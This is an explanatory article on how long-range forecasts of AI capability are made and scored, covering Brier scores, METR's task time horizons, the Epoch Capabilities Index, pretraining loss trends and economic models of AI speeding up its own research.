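# Long-range forecasts of AI capability and AI-enabled cyberattack: how they are made and how accurate they have been

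## What counts as a long-range AI forecast, and how can one be scored?

A long-range AI forecast is a prediction, made years ahead, of what AI systems will be able to do, when, and with what consequences. Much of the interest is in whether and when AI will take over AI research or break into well-defended computer networks without human help. Both possibilities affect decisions that must be made well in advance, such as how to secure a power grid or whether to regulate the training of new models.

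How far ahead counts as "long-range" is unsettled. According to EA Forum's *Long-range forecasting*, some writers draw the line at ten years, but there is no agreed definition. AI forecasts tend to straddle any such line anyway. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the forecaster Eli Lifland put a 10% chance on the full automation of coding at a leading AI company by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. (The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group founded by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher.)

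Forecasters use five main methods. Trend extrapolation projects a steadily growing quantity forward to the date when it would cross some threshold. A mathematical model uses equations for what drives the trend, such as computing power and research labour, to produce a possible trajectory for each setting of its unknown parameters. Expert judgement provides probabilities or dates estimated by individuals or averaged over a panel. A scenario is a dated story of one possible future, with concrete events that readers can later compare with what happened. An exercise puts people in the roles of governments, companies or attackers and records what they choose to do.

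Large projects combine these methods. *AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2025), a scenario in which AI comes to automate its own development, drew on extrapolated trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

### Why the most likely year is not the median

A careful forecast of when an event will happen is a probability distribution, which divides 100% among the years in which the event could happen and perhaps the possibility that it never does. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 17% to 2028 and 13% to 2029, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later years. The mode, or single most likely year, is 2027, although the forecaster thinks it 80% likely that the event will not happen that year. The median, the date by which the event has an even chance of having happened, is the end of 2029, because 20 + 17 + 13 = 50. Both dates are accurate summaries of the same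 beliefs.

Those numbers are not unusual. If an event has a constant 10% chance of happening in each year that it hasn't happened yet, the first year is the most likely one, because the event can happen in a later year only if it hasn't happened before then. The chance is 10% for the first year, 9% for the second, 8.1% for the third, and so on. But the chance that the event has happened within T years is 1 − 0.9ᵀ, which first exceeds 50% in the seventh year. Events can be late by much more than they can be early. In Lifland's forecast above, the 10% date is five years before the median, and the 90% date is more than fifty years after it.

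Some press coverage has overlooked the distinction between a forecast's mode and its median. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, 2027 was its authors' modal year for artificial general intelligence (AGI); Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's 2031. After the group published a new model that December, several newspapers, including the Guardian and the Washington Post, compared the old mode with the new model's output and reported a delay. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objects to the comparison, while conceding that the group had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently. The medians had moved later, but the newspapers' comparison also included the gap that already existed between the mode and the medians.

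Running a model with every parameter at its median value gives a date that is often not the median of the model's forecast, though it can look like one. For example, suppose a milestone requires both enough chips and a new algorithm, and each independently has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. Setting both to their medians gives 2030, but the chance that both have arrived by then is only 25%, so the median date for the milestone is later.

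### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters are well calibrated if their probabilities match how often events happen. For example, about a fifth of the events they gave a 20% chance should occur. Calibration alone is easy to achieve and doesn't make a forecast useful. Where it rains one day in five, someone who forecasts a 20% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet.

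The Brier score also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones. For a single forecast it is (f − x)², where f is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The scorer averages this over all the questions, and lower is better. If an event happens, a 20% forecast scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and an 80% forecast scores 0.04. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

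The squaring keeps people honest. If the true chance is p, the score that a forecaster can expect from stating f works out as (f − p)² + p(1 − p). Nothing the forecaster does affects the last term, which is the event's own uncertainty, and the first term vanishes only when f equals p. So neither bravado nor timidity pays on average. (Some researchers also use a logarithmic score, which punishes false certainty much harder: 0% on something that then happens costs an infinite penalty, where the Brier score stops at 1.)

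Scoring forecasters reliably takes many forecasts, and a predicted date for a major AI milestone provides only one. Suppose one forecaster gives the milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, another gives it 5%, and it arrives that year. Their squared errors are 0.64 and about 0.90, so the first did better. But the outcome favours the first forecaster's view by only four to one, which a modest prior doubt about that view would cancel. If the milestone doesn't arrive that year, the result barely favours either view, since both forecasters thought that outcome likely. With a hundred independent forecasts at 20%, about twenty should come true, give or take four, so it would be fairly easy to notice if the right figure had been 10%. With ten forecasts, the expected count is two if 20% is right and one if 10% is right, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

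Scenarios do even worse if readers grade them as a whole. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the writers chose what they thought most likely for the main points, then had to fill in details that were each improbable. Even ten independent details with an 80% chance each would all come true only 11% of the time.

### Scoring before the date arrives

A long-range forecast can be checked before its end date by measuring how fast the world is moving along its predicted path. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) does this for a scenario whose climax falls in 2027. It gives each of the scenario's numerical predictions a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1x means on pace and 0.5x means half as fast. If the scenario has a quantity doubling twice in a year and it doubles once, the multiplier is 0.5x. Combining many such multipliers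 gives an overall pace, which was about 0.65x for 2025 on the paper's first count. Dividing the scenario's timeline by that pace gives a revised one, in which an event predicted 24 months out would come after about 37 months.

The weak point is the assumption that the ratio will hold. The later part of *AI 2027* depends on AI speeding up AI research, an effect that early measurements hardly capture. Slower growth in computing power or staff would instead slow progress, and Lifland and Kokotajlo adjusted their dates for that.

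Early indicators can similarly be used to test models. In August 2026, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model, which uses Kokotajlo's parameters, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by 1.7 times or more that November. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, then estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) derived from this estimate a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI alone. Taken at face value, this gives the model a Brier score above 0.92 on the question, which counts against it well before any of its headline dates.

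But the indicator is itself an estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. Evidence from uplift, meaning how much faster people work with AI than without it, is even less precise. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares two ways of asking about it. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported working up to 12 times faster. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the newest models instead of returning to an older one, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its headcount. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. The two figures come from different companies and use different baselines, so they do not directly contradict each other, but a ninefold difference is large for an indicator.

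### Why AI forecasts are hard to check

Vague wording is an old problem. Among the forecasts that Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, collected is one from 1964 that automation would have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Would a program that did well on IQ tests and nothing else have counted? Today's forecasters try harder. The AI Futures Project uses a ladder of milestones, and other writers have borrowed several of them:

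| Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Superhuman Coder (SC) | Does the best human coder's job on AI research tasks, faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies |
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Roughly, a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI |
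| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | Surpasses the company's top researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher there |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) | Surpasses the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

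*AI 2027* used the superhuman coder (SC) as a milestone. The AI Futures Project, which published it, has since switched to the automated coder (AC). One of its members described AC as somewhat weaker than SC in the discussion under *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. "AGI" is the most common term, but it has no agreed meaning. The group treats it as top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI).

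These definitions are much better than "high-IQ machines", but several of them describe a choice that no company is likely to face. No company will dismiss all its engineers to test whether AC has arrived, so someone will have to judge what a company would prefer. The blog Planned Obsolescence defines AI research as fully automated when the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and lose less than 25% of its rate of progress on relevant benchmarks. This definition is more exact but just as hypothetical. The choice of definition also greatly affects the forecast dates. The blog's author reckons that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median. In a 2023 survey of AI academics cited by the AI Futures Project, the median for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

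Some forecasters predict the timing of something other than a capability. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists other things people may mean by "timelines", including the time until some effect on the physical world and the time until human decisions can no longer change the course of events. As a result, two people whose timelines differ by five years may be predicting different events.

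A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, so its score can't measure much further progress once models solve nearly all of them. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair problems, the best result at the end of 2025 was 81%, which left 19 points to record all later progress. Forecasters have therefore turned to measures without a built-in ceiling, especially the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a stated reliability. But Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what time horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite one does. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes the AI Futures Model because a single parameter, governing whether successive doublings of the horizon get easier, could shift AC from 2028 to 2049.

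Outcomes are also few, and they are correlated. If SAR comes early, TED-AI probably does too, at least in the AI Futures Project's view, so the table's six rows provide far fewer than six independent tests. Tadepalli points out that people with longer timelines reject this link because they expect the step from SAR to TED-AI to wait on data from outside AI research. If they are right, the milestones are closer to separate tests, and an early SAR would be weak evidence about when the others will arrive.

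Forecasts that depend on a condition are harder to score. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues forecast that SAR would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and in the same post they urged the industry to pause. If companies take that advice and 2027 passes without SAR, the forecast is void, and people will argue about whether the slowdown was substantial. A forecaster can avoid this problem by also giving the probability of a slowdown and the probability of the milestone if one happens. Someone who thinks a milestone is 60% likely without a slowdown and 10% likely with one, and who puts the chance of a slowdown at 25%, gives the milestone an overall probability of 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10% = 47.5%, which can be scored whether or not a slowdown happens.

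### What is known about long horizons

Research on forecasting in general offers limited help. Muehlhauser looked for the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and mostly found reasons why it teaches so little. Forecasters seldom stated their confidence, and there was rarely a simple baseline to compare them with, so nobody could tell whether a good record reflected skill or easy questions. The best-known modern evidence, from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, mostly concerns events one to six months away.

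However, Tetlock had put longer questions to specialists in 1988 and 1997, and the last of these reached its deadline in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. The questions asked how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and (in 1997 only) how likely various borders were to change. Forecasts on both subjects were less accurate over longer periods, but accuracy fell faster for borders: the Brier score worsened by about 0.005 for each extra year, against 0.002 for nuclear weapons, or by 0.125 and 0.05 over 25 years. Specialists in nuclear proliferation clearly beat the other forecasters on nuclear weapons, averaging 0.034 against 0.057. Both groups were well calibrated, but the specialists were better at identifying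 which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers. Specialists in border conflicts did no better than the other forecasters on borders (0.097 against 0.092).

So skilful forecasting 25 years ahead is possible, which some sceptics had denied. But the evidence is thin, with only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and India, Pakistan and North Korea were the only nuclear "yes" cases. Forecasters answered in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of all answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues also chose subjects that gave forecasters a reasonable chance of success, because borders and nuclear arsenals change slowly and past cases show roughly how often they change. AI capability changes within months, and milestones like SAR have no past cases to count.

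## How do forecasters extrapolate from the tasks AI can already do?

Forecasters have no past cases of automated AI research to count, so they rely heavily on trends, above all the growth of the time horizon. The time horizon is measured in human working time, which puts a task that takes a person three seconds and one that takes a week on the same scale.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The method starts with a collection of tasks, such as the 170 used in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). Sixty-six were single steps lasting seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Another 97, mostly software tasks, lasted between one minute and 30 hours, including a nine-minute task to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. The last seven were machine-learning research problems rated at eight hours each.

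Researchers then time skilled people as they attempt the tasks. METR's participants had about five years of relevant experience on average and spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. METR's researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no human timings.

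Next come the AI agents, each consisting of a model and some software that lets it run commands and use tools. Each agent tries each task about eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. For each agent, the researchers then fit a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

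Here p is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t. Fitting the curve to the agent's results gives h, which sets the curve's position, and β, which sets its steepness. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which p is 80%. With natural logarithms, it equals h/4^(1/β).

In the 2025 data, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. A fivefold gap implies a β of about 0.86, which gives an agent about a 12% chance of completing a task ten times longer than its 50% horizon. The gap can be much wider. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 14 hours at 50% reliability and one hour at 80%.

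The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often misread it as the time for which an AI can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. Success rates also vary among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI has an even chance at every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

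Finally, the researchers plot each agent's horizon against its model's release date and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, which corresponds to exponential growth. GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, which METR added in April 2025, had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes. The estimated doubling time was 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. For the 80% horizon, it was 204 days.

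Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the method uses release dates only at this last stage, so nothing in it forces the points onto a line. Kwa and colleagues were more confident of the slope than of any single point. If the suite's tasks happen to be easy for their length, every model's horizon comes out too high, but the doubling time barely changes.

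### Newer versions and the present figures

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released in January, enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number of long ones (eight hours or more) from 14 to 31. The recent trend became steeper:

| Models released | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with the old estimates for the earliest models) |
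| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two columns cover mostly the same models but use different tasks. With the new tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, which makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The slope therefore depends less on the choice of tasks than the individual horizons do, but a different choice can still change it by about a fifth.

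Within months, the new suite was too easy to measure the newest models reliably. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, scored about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval was wide because the model solved nearly every task, leaving few to show where its limit lay. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists as "at least 16 hours". METR's 95% interval was 8.5 to 55 hours. Alongside that entry, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its current tasks.

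On 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results from a replacement suite with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

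### From a trend to a date

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when AI will reach a horizon of one working month, which Kwa and colleagues set at 167 hours. Growing from 16 hours to 167 is a 10.4-fold increase, or 3.4 doublings (log₂ 10.4). That takes 14 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and 24 if it doubles every seven. Counted from May 2026, the horizon would reach one month in mid-2027 or spring 2028. If the forecaster instead starts from a 40-hour week in November 2026 and uses a doubling time of 3.6 months, the growth takes a little over seven months, which also gives mid-2027. The original paper's extrapolation, made when seven months was the best estimate of the doubling time, gave a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

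The forecast also depends on the starting point. If the true horizon of Mythos Preview was 8.5 hours, reaching a working month would take 4.3 doublings, or 17 months at four months per doubling. If it was 55 hours, it would take only 1.6 doublings, or six months. Requiring 80% reliability adds at least two more doublings, and nearly four if the gap is as wide as Todd's figures for Opus 4.6 imply.

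The doubling time depends on which years the forecaster thinks are relevant. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the best horizon any model would have at the end of the year. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised the median to 24 hours because growth might recently have sped up. By early March, after Opus 4.6, Cotra thought the software forecasts already looked much too conservative.

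### Exponential or faster than exponential?

These calculations all assume that every doubling takes the same time, but many forecasters expect later doublings to come faster. The usual reason, which Todd gives, is that an AI that has learned to plan and correct its own errors over several weeks should need to learn little more to do so over several months. On this view, beyond some point the length of a task is no longer an obstacle.

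A reader of Todd's article objected that people do not develop this way. A junior programmer who gets good at features that take several weeks doesn't automatically become as good as a senior one at guiding a million-line project over several years. Very long tasks may require skills that shorter ones don't. If so, later doublings could be as hard as earlier ones, or harder.

The disagreement hardly affects near-term forecasts, but it largely determines long-term ones. All three scenarios in the table start with a task length of 16 hours that first doubles in four months. Each later doubling then takes 10% less time than the one before, the same time, or 10% more.

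| Target horizon | Doublings needed | Each 10% shorter | Equal | Each 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 12 months | 14 months | 15 months |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 21 months | 28 months | 38 months |
| A hundred working years | 13.6 | 30 months | 54 months | 106 months |

If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the doubling times (4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + …) add up to 40 months, at which point the horizon becomes infinite. Taken literally, this means that AI would match human experts on tasks of any length. If full automation of coding requires that, it would happen within those 40 months on this curve but never under plain exponential growth.

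This is why changing one parameter of the AI Futures Model can shift its forecast date for the automated coder by two decades. Thomas Kwa, who wrote METR's criticism of this sensitivity, suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine the parameter's value.

METR reports that for models released up to March 2025, an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date). It also rejects a logistic curve, which would level off, because growth has shown no sign of slowing. But that comparison doesn't include the most recent models. The shorter doubling times since 2023 and 2024 could mean that doublings keep getting quicker, or that growth sped up once and has been exponential since, and these are hard to tell apart over only a few doublings.

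### What pooling benchmarks adds

A second measure of progress, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI, combines 37 benchmarks into one number. It uses item-response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together, from the results alone. An old model and a new one may have no benchmark in common, because the old one would score zero on newer tests and the new one would get full marks on older tests. If models from the years between have taken both an older and a newer test, their scores show how much harder the newer test is, so the index can place the old and new models on one scale.

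Pooling benchmarks makes the index less dependent on the quirks of any one suite and brings in subjects other than software. When a benchmark saturates, it stops influencing the index, but the series can continue. Nguyen and Fithian note that the units mean nothing outside the index. A forecaster can extend the line to a higher score but can't say what work an AI with that score would do without comparing the score with something else. Todd made such a comparison for Mythos Preview. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had tracked METR's horizons fairly well, so Todd inferred a horizon of about 40 hours at 50% reliability, which is longer than the longest task in METR's suite (30 hours).

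The ECI also began rising faster in 2024, its slope roughly doubling around the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to work through a problem at length before answering. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of short posts, splits the trend by company. Scores for OpenAI's models began rising faster in 2024, and scores for Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company's slope roughly doubled once, and the industry as a whole did not speed up twice. That looks more like a single change of method that the two companies adopted at different times than a self-reinforcing process.

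The split also helps explain why two measures of Mythos Preview seemed to disagree. On Anthropic's version of the index, the model represented about six months of progress in two months, yet outside estimates put it on Epoch's existing trend. Todd guessed that the two indices contained different mixtures of tests. A reader replied that both charts used the same Anthropic scores, and that the second only converted them so that it could include models from OpenAI and Google. If so, Mythos Preview was well ahead of Anthropic's own past trend and about level with the industry's, which is what one would expect if Anthropic was catching up.

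One of Epoch AI's measures shows no acceleration. A single straight line best fits results from WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions, so the speed-up may be partly confined to work that companies train for. The time horizon and the ECI both draw heavily on such work, so their agreement about 2024 is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated measures would be.

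### Pretraining loss

A third trend comes from an earlier stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text before it learns to follow instructions or solve problems. The loss is the average of −log q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of four corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower values of both measures mean better predictions.

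Companies rarely publish these figures, but OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's record on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The paper argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from this one process of learning to predict, and proposes perplexity as a common measure for safety standards. METR analysed the record two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), fitting two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI had tested all of these models on the same unseen sample of its own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell by roughly 2% a year and then by 14% a year.

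It is less clear whether forecasters should extrapolate the steep part, which covers less than a year. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a mundane explanation. OpenAI had reportedly failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. When it solved the problem, around March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research and unused computing power within months. If gw is right, the steep line reflects this backlog and should flatten once OpenAI has worked through it. gw presents this as the default explanation but doesn't claim that it is certain. It fits the timing well but doesn't rule out that AI also helped.

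Pretraining loss and the capability indices also don't always change together. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, mostly because of reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect that training because it comes afterward, a point Kaplan (2026) also stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which publishes Anthropic's own curve. In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend, but neither the ECI nor METR's index, the MCI, did.

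Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that loss and benchmark scores diverge because models differ in how much they gain from producing more output. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, whereas a benchmark score also reflects what it achieves by reasoning over thousands of tokens. A model that gets better at prediction may therefore not improve as much at solving problems.

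Loss is a useful early signal about the next generation of models, but it is a poor guide to long-range dates because nobody knows what loss an automated coder would have. Loss also can't keep falling forever, because even a perfect model couldn't predict every word of a text.

### Are the human timings good enough?

The time horizon is still the measure with the units that are easiest to understand, and critics have concentrated on it. Some of their objections concern the level of the horizon and others its growth. An error in the level shifts every forecast date by the same amount. If every horizon were ten times too long, for example, a forecaster who assumes a four-month doubling time would have to add 13 months to each date. An error in the doubling time has a larger effect the further ahead the forecast looks.

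Errors in measuring how long tasks take humans mostly affect the estimated time horizons, not how fast they grow. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while treating each human time as uncertain, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic timing error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate could also be biased if stronger people tended to take on the harder tasks, because long tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

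Estimates of an AI's time horizon depend more on whose completion times are used than on noise in those times. When METR tested AI agents on fixing issues in its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The agents performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore advises interpreting a two-hour horizon as two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer. Measured against an experienced insider, the horizon is perhaps two to four doublings shorter.

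Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, question a more basic assumption in METR's formula, that making a task ten times longer always makes it harder by the same amount. The formula assumes this because difficulty in it rises in a straight line with log t. They replaced the line with a flexible curve shared by all the models, which predicted held-out results better. The curve is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially. But some of that growth came where the curve is nearly flat, and nobody can tell from tasks of up to 30 hours whether it will be flat or steep between a week and a year.

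Long tasks are scarce, and METR had human timings for only five of the 31 in version 1.1. It estimated the rest. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) acknowledged the problem, calling the suite "nearly saturated" only weeks after its release. The November suite extends the range, but the human times for its longest tasks are also estimates. Timing such tasks properly is expensive because several experts would each have to spend weeks on a single task, and some would fail.

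### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and critics say they are unrepresentative. METR agrees that time horizons on these tasks may not match those for other work, but it defends the growth trend. It has found similar exponential growth in other fields, from very different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A forecast for one kind of work therefore needs a horizon measured on that kind of work, and researchers have since made separate estimates for hacking.

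The tasks are also unusually tidy, each with complete instructions and a program that checks the answer. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. Later evidence has confirmed that agents do worse on messier work. One study summarized in METR's *Notes* found that maintainers would reject about half of recent AI agents' code changes that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified.

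The two rates may not stay similar. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks where a program can check the answer, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that every task in METR's original suite can be checked this way. As companies spend more on such training, AI could improve faster at checkable tasks than at others. METR's comparison of messy and tidy tasks covers models only up to early 2025, when this kind of training was fairly new.

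The November update included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. AI research depends on a similar kind of judgement when researchers choose which experiment to run. These results show a gap at only one date, so a forecaster would need results from several generations of models to know whether it is closing.

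## How do forecasters model AI that speeds up AI research?

Extending a trend such as the time horizon assumes that the things driving it (mainly chips, researchers and better algorithms) keep growing as before. AI that does part of the research undermines that assumption, because how capable AI is then affects how fast it improves. Forecasters build this feedback into mathematical models to estimate how strong it is.

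### From brains to feedback loops

Early forecasters based their predictions on the computing power of the human brain. According to AI Futures Project, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations a brain performs per second and predicted in 1988 that AI would match it by 2010. In 1999, he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same method and predicted the late 2020s.

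Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a brain. Cotra also forecast improvements in algorithms and counted them as extra computation, so an algorithm that halves the computation needed to train an equally capable model counts as a doubling of computation. Actual training computation multiplied by these gains is called effective compute, which later forecasting models use to measure progress. Cotra's median date for AI as consequential as the Industrial Revolution was 2050.

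Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy then added the effect of AI on its own development, in a model that Epoch AI coded and presented in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Davidson split research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and estimated how much effective compute separates AI that can do 20% of them from AI that can do them all. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he forecast that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do every job, and would become significantly superhuman within another year.

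With Davidson's settings, the model projected AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson assumed, and updated inputs move the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The inputs alone therefore caused an error of about ten years. Later models largely kept the structure of Davidson's model.

Davidson and Houlden's later model, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, starts once AI has taken over AI research. In the model, software progress then runs 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. Part of the support for that range comes from a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard equation in economics. The function is also the simplest way to see how the feedback works.

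### Labour, experiment compute and progress

Researchers need computers to test their ideas. A Cobb-Douglas function gives their output R as

R = L^α × K^(1−α)

where L is research labour, K is the computing power available for experiments, and α is the weight of labour, between 0 and 1. Doubling both inputs doubles the output. Doubling labour alone multiplies it by 2^α, or about 1.4 if the two inputs have equal weight.

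Research output improves software, which is only one part of overall progress. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so its growth rate is g_C + g_S, the sum of the growth rates of compute and software. Suppose AI doubles this overall rate while training compute grows as before. Software has to supply the whole increase, so its growth rate rises from g_S to 2(g_C + g_S) − g_C, which is 2 + g_C/g_S times the old rate. That multiple is 3 if compute and software contributed equally before the speedup, and 2.5 if software contributed two thirds.

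Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) analyzes this case, prompted by METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in a year. Cotra also gets a multiple of about 2.5 to 3, but widens it to 2–3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

If experiment compute stays on its old path, multiplying labour by u makes software progress u^α times as fast, where α is the weight given to labour. Making software progress k times as fast therefore takes k^(1/α) times the labour. Cotra gives labour and compute equal weight, so α is ½ and making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour.

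Forecasters mostly guess α, and the answer depends on it heavily:

| Weight of labour (α) | Labour needed for software gains 2x as fast | Labour needed for gains 3x as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7x | 4.8x |
| 0.5 | 4x | 9x |
| 0.35 | 7.2x | 23x |
| 0.2 | 32x | 243x |

Cotra uses "labour" to mean the speed of each researcher, as if everyone at the company lived through several days for each day outside. Multiplying the number of researchers helps much less than multiplying their speed by the same factor, because people duplicate one another's work and wait for one another's results. In the AI Futures Model, speed rises with about the square root of the number of coders. On that assumption, 4 to 9 times the speed is equivalent to 16 to 81 times the staff, and an α of ½ for speed becomes ¼ for headcount.

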